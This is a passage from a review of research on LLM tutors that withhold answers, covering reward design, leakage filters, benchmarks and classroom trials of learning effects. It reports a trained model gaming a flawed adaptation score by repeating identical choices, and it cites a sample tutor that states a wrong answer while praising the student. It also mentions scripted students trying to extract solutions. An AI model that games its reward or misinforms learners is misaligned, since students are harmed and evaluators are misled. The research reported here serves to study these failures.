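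This target is flawed because a tutor can raise y by asking easier questions. A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding why the cost matters, just as VanLehn's physics students treated two blocks as one object because the question included that instruction. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the model usually set harder tasks, such as calculating a download time from the file's size and the download speed.

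The predictions are also questionable. The conversations were between human tutors and students simulated by GPT-3.5, so y largely predicts what another program would say. When two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their rankings hardly correlated with each other (0.06) or with the model's predictions (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real students is the main weakness of their work.

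### Rewarding a whole conversation

A good hint may pay off only several messages later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore scored complete conversations between a tutor model and a simulated student, using this reward:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

After each conversation, the simulated student attempts the problem eight times, and r_sol is the share of correct attempts. LLM judges then check whether the tutor gave away too much and whether its style was suitable. If every verdict is favourable, r_ped is 1; otherwise, r_ped is 0 and a penalty, λ, is deducted. This λ is used differently from the one in the previous formula.

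Suppose the student is solving 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 and the conversation goes one of three ways. The numbers of correct attempts are invented.

| What happens | Correct attempts | Verdict | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.75 | Reward if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor asks questions and the student catches on | 5 of 8 | Accepted | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| The tutor asks questions and the student stays stuck | 1 of 8 | Accepted | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
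| The tutor states the solution | 8 of 8 | Rejected | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

For the last conversation with λ = 0.75, the calculation is 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.25.

With no penalty, stating the solution always scores highest. With λ at 0.75, good guidance scores higher than stating the solution, but guidance that doesn't help the student still scores lower. With λ at 1.5, even a conversation that leaves the student with no correct attempts scores higher than one that gives the solution away. Setting the penalty therefore settles the assistance dilemma in advance. Choosing a high value means assuming that no student is ever stuck enough to be better off being told the solution, which is hard to reconcile with the research on beginners.

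During training, the tutor held eight conversations about each problem. The researchers compared the rewards and adjusted the model to make the higher-reward conversations more likely. A training run cost about $400 in computing. The next table gives the results on 500 new problems. "Gain" is the number of percentage points by which the simulated student's success rate rose from before the conversation to after it.

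| Tutor | Gain | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Same model trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Same model trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Same model trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

After training with a penalty, the model gave away far fewer solutions than before, and the student still improved more. LearnLM almost never gave a solution away, but it barely helped the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may withhold solutions too strictly for students who need more direct guidance.

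The gain doesn't measure learning, though, because the simulated student made its final attempts with the whole conversation in view and could copy any answer the tutor had given. The student was also a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't get bored or switch to another chatbot. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say a true measure would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned.

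Two of the paper's own sample conversations show that withholding and accuracy don't always go together. The student is asked what answer someone should have gotten after pressing the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and getting 9. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. In the conversation labelled as a good example, the tutor wrongly states that the answer is 81, says it isn't giving the answer away, and then praises the student for repeating 81. The tutor in the conversation labelled as a bad example solves the whole problem and gets 6,561.

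The correctness part of the reward should discourage the first kind of conversation, because a student who finishes with 81 scores nothing. A rule about disclosure would not discourage it, and the tutor also broke that rule in this case.

### Checking each reply before the student sees it

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a separate check between the model and the student. Pisan built such a system for two university courses on data structures, a core topic in programming. It divides help into eight levels:

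| Level | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| H0 | Encourage the student, adding nothing new |
| H1 | Explain what the problem is asking |
| H2 | Direct the student to the idea or course material they need |
| H3 | Ask something that leads towards the next step |
| H4 | Outline the method in prose, with no code |
| H5 | Demonstrate the method by solving another problem |
| H6 | Supply a code outline with the important lines missing |
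| H7 | Give the complete solution |

Before the tutor replies, ordinary program code sets the highest level of help allowed. The code uses records of what the student has mastered and does not use what the student writes, so the student can't argue for a higher limit. A student who has mastered less can get more help. Only an instructor can unlock level H7.

The tutor then drafts a reply. A program removes any solution code that the limit doesn't allow, and in riskier cases an LLM judge checks the draft against the limit. If the judge flags too much help, the tutor rewrites the reply. The judge never sees the student's message, so it is harder for the student to manipulate the judge.

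This design is closer to the older research than a flat ban on answers is. Help varies with the student's knowledge, and a beginner can see a worked example as long as it solves a different problem.

Pisan tuned the system with scripted students, some sincere and some trying to extract the code. At first, the judge sent back 43% of the replies to sincere students for revision, and only about 77% of replies to the others stayed within the limit. These problems arose partly because students who had mastered the topic but had a bug in their code got a limit too low for useful help. Pisan raised the minimum for such students to H4. After several more changes, the judge sent back no replies to sincere students, and every reply to the others stayed within the limit.

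Each run covered only about two dozen messages, and nobody measured learning. One of the changes is also debatable. The tutor originally told students exactly what was wrong, such as writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Pisan treated this as giving away the answer and had the tutor point to the area and ask a question instead. That may suit a student who can then find the error, but Koedinger and Aleven, drawing on the Cognitive Tutor experiments, advise against withholding an explanation that a student needs.

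Stricter checks can make a tutor much less useful. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, tested a system in which every reply has to satisfy one of five rules:

- A0: ask for the student's next step, without revealing any of the solution
- A1: suggest a smaller goal, but not the decisive calculation
- A2: state a concept without applying it to the problem
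- A3: name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out
- A4: give a worked answer, if a teacher, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy has authorised it for that problem

A program checks the tutor's reply for forbidden numbers, equations and operations. If it finds any, the student gets a stock reply suited to the rule instead. Kadir ran 599 replies from Gemini 3.5 through the strict version of the program. A majority of three LLM judges flagged 181 replies for giving away too much before the check and none after it. But the program had replaced 581 of the 599 replies, and the average helpfulness rating fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. Stock replies that always suggested a smaller goal, without any LLM tutor, scored slightly higher, at 1.37.

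Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a tutoring prompt and no check, had only 19 replies flagged and scored 1.90 for helpfulness. Kadir notes that Google has built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini since the 2.5 series, though this comparison can't show whether they caused these results. A good prompt may sometimes offer a better balance than a strict filter, at least when students aren't trying to get around it.

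Even the count of zero is doubtful, because the LLM judges missed most of the leaks that people noticed. In a separate set of conversations that included attempts to extract the answer, Kadir had three people rate replies from before and after a fuller version of the check. At least two of them saw a leak in 32 of 117 replies before it and 16 of 119 after it. The LLM judges caught only about a tenth of these leaks. The raters often disagreed, so the line between a hint and a leak isn't clear even to people.

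### How benchmarks score a tutor

Researchers compare tutors on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three that other researchers often use. MRBench rates tutors' replies on eight aspects of teaching and includes human ratings, which showed that LLM judges were often unreliable on the subtler aspects. TutorBench uses expert-written scoring guides for six science and mathematics subjects. MathTutorBench uses a model trained to recognise good scaffolding, and its results show that a model can be good at mathematics without being good at teaching it.

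MathTutorBench also tests separately whether a tutor can find a student's mistake. Training can improve a tutor's scaffolding without improving this skill. After Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their small model with λ = 1.25, its scaffolding was rated above a human teacher's 57% of the time on the benchmark, up from 37%. But its score for locating mistakes fell from 0.39 to 0.35 out of 1, and it still corrected only about 5% of them. Such a tutor could ask better questions but base them on a wrong diagnosis of the student's mistake.

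Most of these scoring methods include an item on leakage, but they define it differently. Scarlatos and colleagues asked only whether the tutor held back the final answer, so GPT-4o's reply about the strawberries got full marks even though it had done half the problem for the student. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the tutor withheld both the answer and the key steps, and the same reply would probably fail that test. Kadir also counts a hint as a leak if it narrows the search so much that the student no longer has to work out the key step.

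Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark to check whether tutors treat students differently according to background, but their scoring guide is convenient to try out. It scores each reply on five yes-or-no items. Two of them, on recognising a mistake and correcting it tactfully, don't apply to a student who has only said they don't know what to do with x on both sides of 5x − 3 = 2x + 9. Three replies to this student would score as follows on the other three items.

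| Reply | Withholds the answer and key steps? | Guides the student in small steps? | Gives the student something to do next? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 4." | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| A full solution with a reason for each step, then "Now solve 7x − 4 = 3x + 8 and explain your first move." | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| "What could you do to both sides so that x appears on only one of them?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |

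The middle reply follows the advice from the worked-example research quite closely. The student sees the method and the reasons for it, then immediately solves a matching problem and explains a step. It may well be the best of the three for a beginner, but it scores no better on the leakage item than "x = 4". The question gets full marks on that item whether or not the student knows how to answer it.

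The guide warns only against "premature" disclosure, so a judge could be more lenient after a student has struggled for a long time. But in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the conversation ends once the tutor reveals or confirms the answer, so a tutor that shows a solution cannot set the matching problem in a later message.

A tutor that uses a different problem for its example, as Pisan's system does, avoids revealing the student's answer but can still be penalized. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave one of their judges a sample reply to reject, in which the tutor responds to a student who is confused about simplifying fractions. The tutor explains that you divide top and bottom by their greatest common divisor, then shows that 12/16 becomes 3/4 and 10/20 becomes 1/2. The reply is only a few sentences, but the researchers call it "excessively long" in the judge's instructions. They also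 say that the student should do most of the talking, which is impossible while the student is reading an example. Their leakage judge is more flexible and lets a tutor explain part of a problem in more detail if the student doesn't understand.

Teachers, too, often prefer tutors that ask questions. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), Google had educators compare pairs of AI tutors, and one educator dismissed a tutor that "simply gave the answers" as offering "no real learning, just regurgitation". The complaint is reasonable if the tutor gave bare answers, but a benchmark that penalizes every disclosed answer also penalizes good explanations that include one.

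The choice of judge is another complication. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, a newer benchmark in which Gemini 2.0 Flash decides which of two tutors did better and is also one of the tutors compared. Careful preparation can make a judge more dependable. Zhao and colleagues refined their scoring guide in four rounds of discussion with human raters, after which the judge's agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the item. This agreement shows that the judge applied the guide as people did, but not that the guide rewards the right things.

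### When a better score means worse teaching

Training a tutor to score well can make any flaw in the scoring worse. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, designed a score for how well a tutor adapts to its student. They gave a leading model 2,000 descriptions of students and asked it to plan five activities for each, including the difficulty of the material and the amount of support. The score was the average match between the model's choices and what learning research recommends for that kind of student.

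They then trained a second model to improve the plans with the lowest scores. Their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Further checks ruled out the switch to a second model as the cause of this drop.

The score was calculated as if the student knew no more at the fifth activity than at the first. Suppose direct guidance earns 1 point for a beginner and light coaching earns 0.5. A plan with direct guidance in all five activities averages 1, while a plan that switches to light coaching for the last two averages 0.8, so fading lowers the score. The trained model learned to exploit this by repeating the same choices throughout every plan, and the educators noticed the repetition.

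Rewarding a tutor for each message that withholds the answer could have the same effect, because the tutor scores highest by never revealing it, however long the student has been stuck. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduce this risk by judging the whole conversation and also rewarding the student's success, but the risk returns if the penalty is large enough.

### Do benchmark scores predict learning?

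Little evidence links a tutor's score to what students learn. Scarlatos, Dinucu-Jianu, Pisan, Kadir and their co-workers measured how tutors behave but did not test students. The LearnLM team wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how well high ratings from experts translate into learning, and Google has since tried LearnLM with students in classrooms. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on LLM tutors and finds many evaluations of teaching quality, much less evidence about learning gains, and the least about transfer or delayed retention.

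In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) rated hints from 18 models on five automatic measures, including leakage. The measures conflicted, because hints that gave more information also tended to reveal more of the answer. The researchers then tested the best model with 41 recent graduates. Participants answered about 22% more questions with hints than without, but they rated only about 27% of the hints as informative, and the automatic scores only partly matched what they found helpful. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the hints improve learning, since students can misjudge which kind of help teaches them most.

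To test directly whether benchmark scores predict learning, researchers would need to randomly assign students to several tutors with clearly different scores, give everyone the same unassisted exam some days later, and check whether the tutors with higher benchmark scores had students with higher exam scores. One tutor should show beginners a worked example before asking them anything. If its students did well despite its poor score on answer leakage, the benchmark would need to change.

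## Do students learn more when an LLM withholds answers than when it gives them?

A researcher could test this by giving two groups of students the same LLM tutor, having it state answers to one group and withhold them from the other, and then testing everyone without it. Ler concludes in *Balancing the Equation*, a review of research on AI in mathematics teaching, that nobody has run this trial yet. Several experiments come close, but students who could get answers freely did worse on the later test in some of them and better in others. The difference seems to depend largely on what the students used the chatbot for.

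### Open and guarded chatbots in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of answers. The third had no AI, only ordinary resources such as the textbook. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group that had none.

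| Group | Grades during practice | Grades on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the average grade of students without AI, so students with GPT Base didn't lose 17 marks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the loss to 0.19 SD, or about five marks out of 100. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so learned less.

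The trial is good evidence that free access to answers can harm learning, but much weaker evidence that withholding them helps. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

GPT Tutor and GPT Base also differed in the information they were given, not only in what they disclosed. According to an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Tutor's prompt contained the solution to each problem, the common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints bit by bit. GPT Base had no such notes.

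The notes probably mattered. Students with GPT Tutor got much higher practice grades than students with GPT Base, even though they had to do more of the work. If the chatbots had differed only in how much they gave away, the GPT Tutor group's grades should have been lower. One likely explanation is that GPT Tutor's help was more accurate. A student who copies a wrong answer loses the mark and may also learn the mistake, so errors in GPT Base's answers could explain part of the gap between the groups on the exam.

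The students didn't notice the harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, while those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", so a better tutor might have produced a real gain.

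### Socratic chatbots against open ones

A few smaller experiments compare a Socratic chatbot, which guides students with questions and hints, with one that answers directly. Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, ran one with 122 students aged 14 to 18 from two high schools. Students with the Socratic chatbot were more engaged and interacted with it more, but they didn't learn significantly more, and a larger share of them found the AI less helpful. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of an SD.

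In another part of the study, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar with the help of an AI's prediction. Those who also saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning guessed more accurately. They still had the AI's help while guessing, so this was a gain in performance, not learning.

The open chatbot did better in an experiment on nuclear safety protocols, a subject the researchers chose because participants would know nothing about it. Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes, in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, showed 50 people an instructional video and tested them. The participants then worked through questions with one of three systems and took a final test straight away:

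- an open chatbot
- a Socratic chatbot that gave hints but never final answers
- a program without a chat, which adjusted the difficulty of the questions according to signals from a brain-sensing headband

People who used the open chatbot improved over 0.8 SD more than people who used either of the other systems. Most of the open chatbot's users had just asked for the answers. People who used the Socratic chatbot tried at first to reason through the hints, then gradually disengaged.

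Clin Deffarges and colleagues attribute this result to the timing of the test and don't see it as a sign of deeper learning. They may be right, since Roediger and Karpicke's students also did better after rereading when tested five minutes later, but worse when tested after a week.

The kind of question probably mattered too. Most of the questions were about facts, and a hint does little for a student who missed a fact in the video and can't work it out. A student stuck on 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 can at least try something and check whether it works.

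A study in a graduate course on mobile robotics suggests that the benefits of Socratic questions may take weeks to appear. Sixty-six students used one of two tutors for six weeks. One tutor asked Socratic questions, and the other taught students to write better prompts. The two groups did about equally well on the tasks, but students with the Socratic tutor learned more in the later sessions, although they found their tutor less efficient. In a three-week project that followed, 52 students used an ordinary, unrestricted LLM, and those who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask it for help with understanding. Because both tutors guided students, we can't tell from this study what withholding answers contributed.

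Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Bassner and others at the Technical University of Munich. Students in an introductory programming course spent 90 minutes on a Java exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that gave scaffolded help, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but a supervised test without AI showed that neither had learned more. The difference between Iris and ChatGPT on the test was only 0.06 SD among the 275 students analyzed. Using ChatGPT did not lower test scores in this study, so the scaffolded tutor had no harm to prevent.

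### Changing how students use the same chatbot

A teacher can also change how students use the chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly varied how learners used an AI tool. The table shows how much better learners did on a later unassisted test if they had used the tool with the change rather than without it.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on test scores |
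|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot notes on each problem and told it to withhold answers (Turkey) | +0.18 SD |
| Replaced open ChatGPT with a scaffolded tutor (Munich) | No detectable difference |
| Gave students a structured sequence of prompts to use | +0.78 SD |
| Required students to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Gave students written advice on using the chatbot | +0.22 SD in one experiment, no gain in another |

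Scores rose in four of the six experiments, but the chatbot refused to give answers in only one of those four. In the other three, students could still ask for answers, and they may have learned more because they had something to do besides ask for them.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Hou and others with 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Compared with students who had just the lecture slides, students with a plain chatbot scored 0.09 SD higher, and students with the chatbot and the prompts scored 0.86 SD higher. Each group had only about 30 students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

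Advising students on how to use an LLM doesn't always help them learn more. In an experiment by Franco and others, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Written advice on using ChatGPT made students less likely to paste the questions into it, but didn't raise their exam scores.

*Beyond Access* (2026) describes a longer attempt, in a four-week statistics programme. Some students had no LLM, some had unrestricted use of one, and some had the same LLM along with training and rules that encouraged them to ask for reasoning and step-by-step hints and to check its output. This third group focused more on reasoning than on final answers. They also tended to do better on quizzes taken without help, but this pattern appeared when the researchers grouped students by how they had behaved. Access to an LLM alone did not reliably predict quiz scores.

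Even a randomised trial may not show why students learned more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that researchers in this field have randomised the tool or the kind of feedback, but have at best partly observed how students divided the thinking between themselves and the AI.

### Students who ask for answers

Most chatbots let users choose whether to ask for a hint or an answer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice as part of three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems. Its prompt contained every solution, so they could get one just by typing "answer?" After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without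 warning, and everyone solved three more alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading-comprehension questions.

| Task | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone after no AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD |

In the first experiment, people in the AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 20% against 11% in the other group. In the second, this difference was too small to be reliable.

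The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that cutoff by asking the assistant, so more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank by more than half.

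At the end of the second experiment, they asked participants in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% |

The group that practised without AI solved 77%. People who had asked the AI for hints did about as well, so the losses were concentrated among those who had asked for answers.

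These results don't establish that hints protect learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who never used it had almost the same experience as the group without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for that group. The assistant can hardly have caused that gap. More likely, people who were better at fractions, or more determined, chose not to use it. The same self-selection could explain some or all of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Those two groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

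The experiments also don't compare having answers with having none. In both fraction experiments, participants who got a practice problem wrong then saw the correct solution, whether or not they had the assistant. The group without AI therefore saw solutions after an attempt, much like the students in the heart-attack lesson who had to respond before seeing the answer. Participants also had little reason to learn, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, and the researchers tested them only in the minutes after removing the assistant.

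Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University saw a similar pattern in a real course. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* evaluated two AI tools for undergraduates learning to write mathematical proofs, a chatbot and a reviewer for students' draft proofs. According to Ler, the chatbot would give an answer if a student pushed for it, whereas the reviewer only showed where the reasoning went wrong.

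Students with access to the tools scored significantly higher on homework than students without them, but the two groups' exam scores were indistinguishable. Students who used the chatbot more often tended to do worse on exams, while those who used the reviewer more often tended to do better. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a newer paper on AI support in a proof course, likewise suggests that AI may help students finish homework without making them better at writing proofs on their own.

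Students decided how much to use each tool, and struggling may lead a student to send more messages. Unlike the chatbot, the reviewer also required students to write a proof before using it, and then gave them feedback on that proof. Either of these differences could have helped students as much as withholding the solution.

### When free access raises scores

In other experiments, students with an unrestricted chatbot did better on the later test than students without one. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All of them had an introductory text, and about half could also use AI. The students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the rest on a test straight afterwards. On a second test about a week later, they were ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD),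 though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

Some of the immediate gain may reflect cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, and the gain fell to 0.15 SD when the researchers excluded everyone who admitted breaking them. Nobody broke the rules on the second, delayed test, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of learning.

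Students with AI spent no more time on the task, but they shifted some of it from writing to reading and searching. A research assistant sorted them by what they had asked ChatGPT to do. Most had used it only for things like explanations and feedback. A week later, these students scored 0.24 SD higher than students without AI, while those who had used ChatGPT only to do the work for them scored 0.24 SD lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second group had just seven students. The sorting is also open to dispute, because Contractor and Reyes put 32% of AI users in the second group in the July 2026 version of the paper but 9% in the later version.

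*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether students should have to read on their own before they can use a chatbot. In the experiment, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could use a GPT-4 tutor the whole time, and a third could use it only after ten minutes of reading.

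Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the text. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected the delay to help, and the difference between the two tutor groups was also uncertain (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, while those who had it throughout began using it gradually as they read.

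The tutor answered questions in both groups, so this wasn't a test of withholding answers. Students who had to wait also had ten minutes less with the tutor. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that students should struggle alone before getting help.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the losses in Turkey unless the effect of AI depends on the task. The next table compares students who had AI with students who didn't, on a test taken without AI. It combines Liu and colleagues' last two experiments with the results for ordinary AI tools that Contractor and Reyes collected.

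| Kind of task | What students worked on | Difference in test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Mathematics problems (Turkey) | −0.19 SD |
| Exercises | Fraction problems | −0.20 SD |
| Exercises | Reading-comprehension questions | −0.42 SD |
| Exercises | Java (Munich) | −0.01 SD |
| Exercises | Python, ages 10 to 17 | −0.05 SD, but +0.41 SD a week later |
| Exercises | Python, university students | +0.25 and +0.42 SD |
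| Exercises | Esperanto lesson and practice questions | +0.04 SD |
| Studying | Economics textbook (Berlin) | +0.34 SD |
| Studying | Text and essay on a technical topic (Middlebury) | +0.28 SD |
| Studying | Construction engineering | +0.09 SD |
| Studying | Orthopaedics | +0.40 SD |
| Studying | Radiation biology | +0.52 SD |
| Studying | Hospital cases in children's heart medicine | −0.07 SD |
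| Studying | Videos on dental skills | +0.67 SD |

Free access mostly helped when students were studying, but often made little difference or did harm when they were working on exercises. This makes sense if students learn from an exercise mainly by doing it, because a chatbot can do the whole exercise and leave them with only an answer to copy. A student reading about gene editing has no single answer to copy and usually asks the chatbot for explanations, which are more like the full worked solution to 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 than the bare "x = 4".

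The pattern is rough. Python exercises don't fit it well, although none of the gains there was clearly more than chance. In one of the two university experiments, the software also accidentally restricted copying and pasting, which may have forced students to do more of the work. Several of the studies of medical and dental students were small, and almost all the tests came soon after the lesson. No study has yet randomly assigned students in a single subject to exercises or reading, with and without AI.

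### Homework outside experiments

In experiments, researchers choose the tool and usually watch students use it, but two large studies cover ordinary schoolwork, where students could use any chatbot they liked.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. They asked students when they had started using generative AI, then compared the changes in their scores after that date with those of students who never started. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18%, average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, and scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

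The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and still got high marks, presumably because AI did it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little or nothing.

The loss is 1.4 SD, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject. Both figures are much larger than the 0.19 SD loss in Turkey, which is a reason for caution. Students also chose when to start using AI. If a student who is losing interest in school starts handing their homework to a chatbot and stops revising at the same time, this method would attribute the whole decline to AI.

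*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems with interactive graph problems, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that involves reading and moving a graph. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

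On supervised placement tests, where students couldn't use AI, they didn't get faster at word problems, and their odds of answering them correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would take a student from 60% correct to about 53%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true drop in odds could be anywhere from about 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, probably because students were using AI during the test.

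Neither study included a tutor that withheld answers, and Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't tell who had used AI. But both studies' findings are consistent with the results from Turkey, and homework in these subjects is largely exercises that a chatbot can complete.

### How the predictions about answers and worked examples fare

The first prediction is too broad. It was that free access to answers raises practice scores but lowers later unassisted test scores, and that withholding answers prevents most of the drop. With free access, however, students in Berlin and Middlebury did better on the test, and students in Munich did no worse. The prediction fits these results better if it is limited to exercises that a chatbot can complete and students can copy.

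Even then, most of the programming results are near zero or positive. Immediate tests may miss some of the harm, since *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who programmed with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. But the younger Python learners showed no such loss after a week.

Almost all the evidence for the claim that withholding answers prevents the drop comes from the Turkish trial. GPT Tutor nearly eliminated the drop, but its notes may have contributed to that result. Liu and colleagues' results for people who asked for hints are consistent with the claim, but self-selection could also explain them.

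The third prediction is that beginners should learn at least as much from worked examples they have to explain as from hints. None of these experiments tested this with an LLM tutor, but the nearest evidence mildly supports it. In Berlin, students with lower starting scores gained most from a tutor that explained things, and people who knew nothing about nuclear safety did worse with hints alone. However, in the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes found that students with higher college grades and admissions-test scores tended to gain more.

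A result from physics points slightly the other way. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) cites a study by Becker and others in which a chatbot and a prepared series of hints both reduced cognitive load more than textbook-style explanations did, with no clear advantage for the chatbot over the hints. But lower cognitive load doesn't necessarily mean more learning, and students who read an explanation don't have to produce one themselves. The paper also warns that students may accept an AI's explanation without thinking it through, the same problem Renkl saw in students who skimmed printed examples.

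Two other studies of AI explanations don't settle the matter either. According to its title, as listed in the references of *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, a paper by Pardos and Bhandari found that help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors. That comparison doesn't show whether students learn more when the help gives away less. Kumar and others had adults practise mathematics online with explanations that GPT-4 had written in advance. Contractor and Reyes note that the participants never used the chatbot itself, so they couldn't ask it for an answer or argue with a hint.

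Pisan plans a trial that would come closer. Students in one course would have either no tutor, the tutor that limits its help, or a version of it that an instructor has set to explain. Two weeks after the unit, everyone would take a test without the tutor. Comparing the two versions should isolate the effect of withholding if they are equally accurate. If the explaining version also asked students to give a reason for each step, the trial would also test the third prediction.

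## Do students learn more with an answer-withholding LLM tutor than with other teaching?

A tutor that withholds answers can be better for students than an ordinary chatbot but no better than a textbook, as GPT Tutor was in Turkey. Schools need to know how such a tutor compares with what students would otherwise have, such as a class, a human tutor, a written hint or a set of practice problems. Good evidence on this is scarce. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which had strong evidence that the tool itself changed what students learned.

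### Compared with a university class

The largest gain comes from a Harvard study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025). It compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students spend much of the time working on problems together instead of listening to a lecture. The 194 participants were taking a physics course for life-science students (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

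In this crossover trial, every student had one lesson in class and another with the tutor, in random order. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students gained roughly twice as much with the tutor as in class, on a test straight after each lesson. Because every student had both kinds of lesson, the difference can't be due to stronger students ending up with the tutor.

The website Live in the Future reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 SD, with students spending 49 minutes with the tutor, against 60 in class. It wrongly describes the trial as a comparison of two separate groups, so its figures warrant some caution. Even a gain of 0.73 SD would move an average student to about the 77th percentile. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3 SD, but effects tend to be larger on a test given right after a single lesson than on a broad exam months later.

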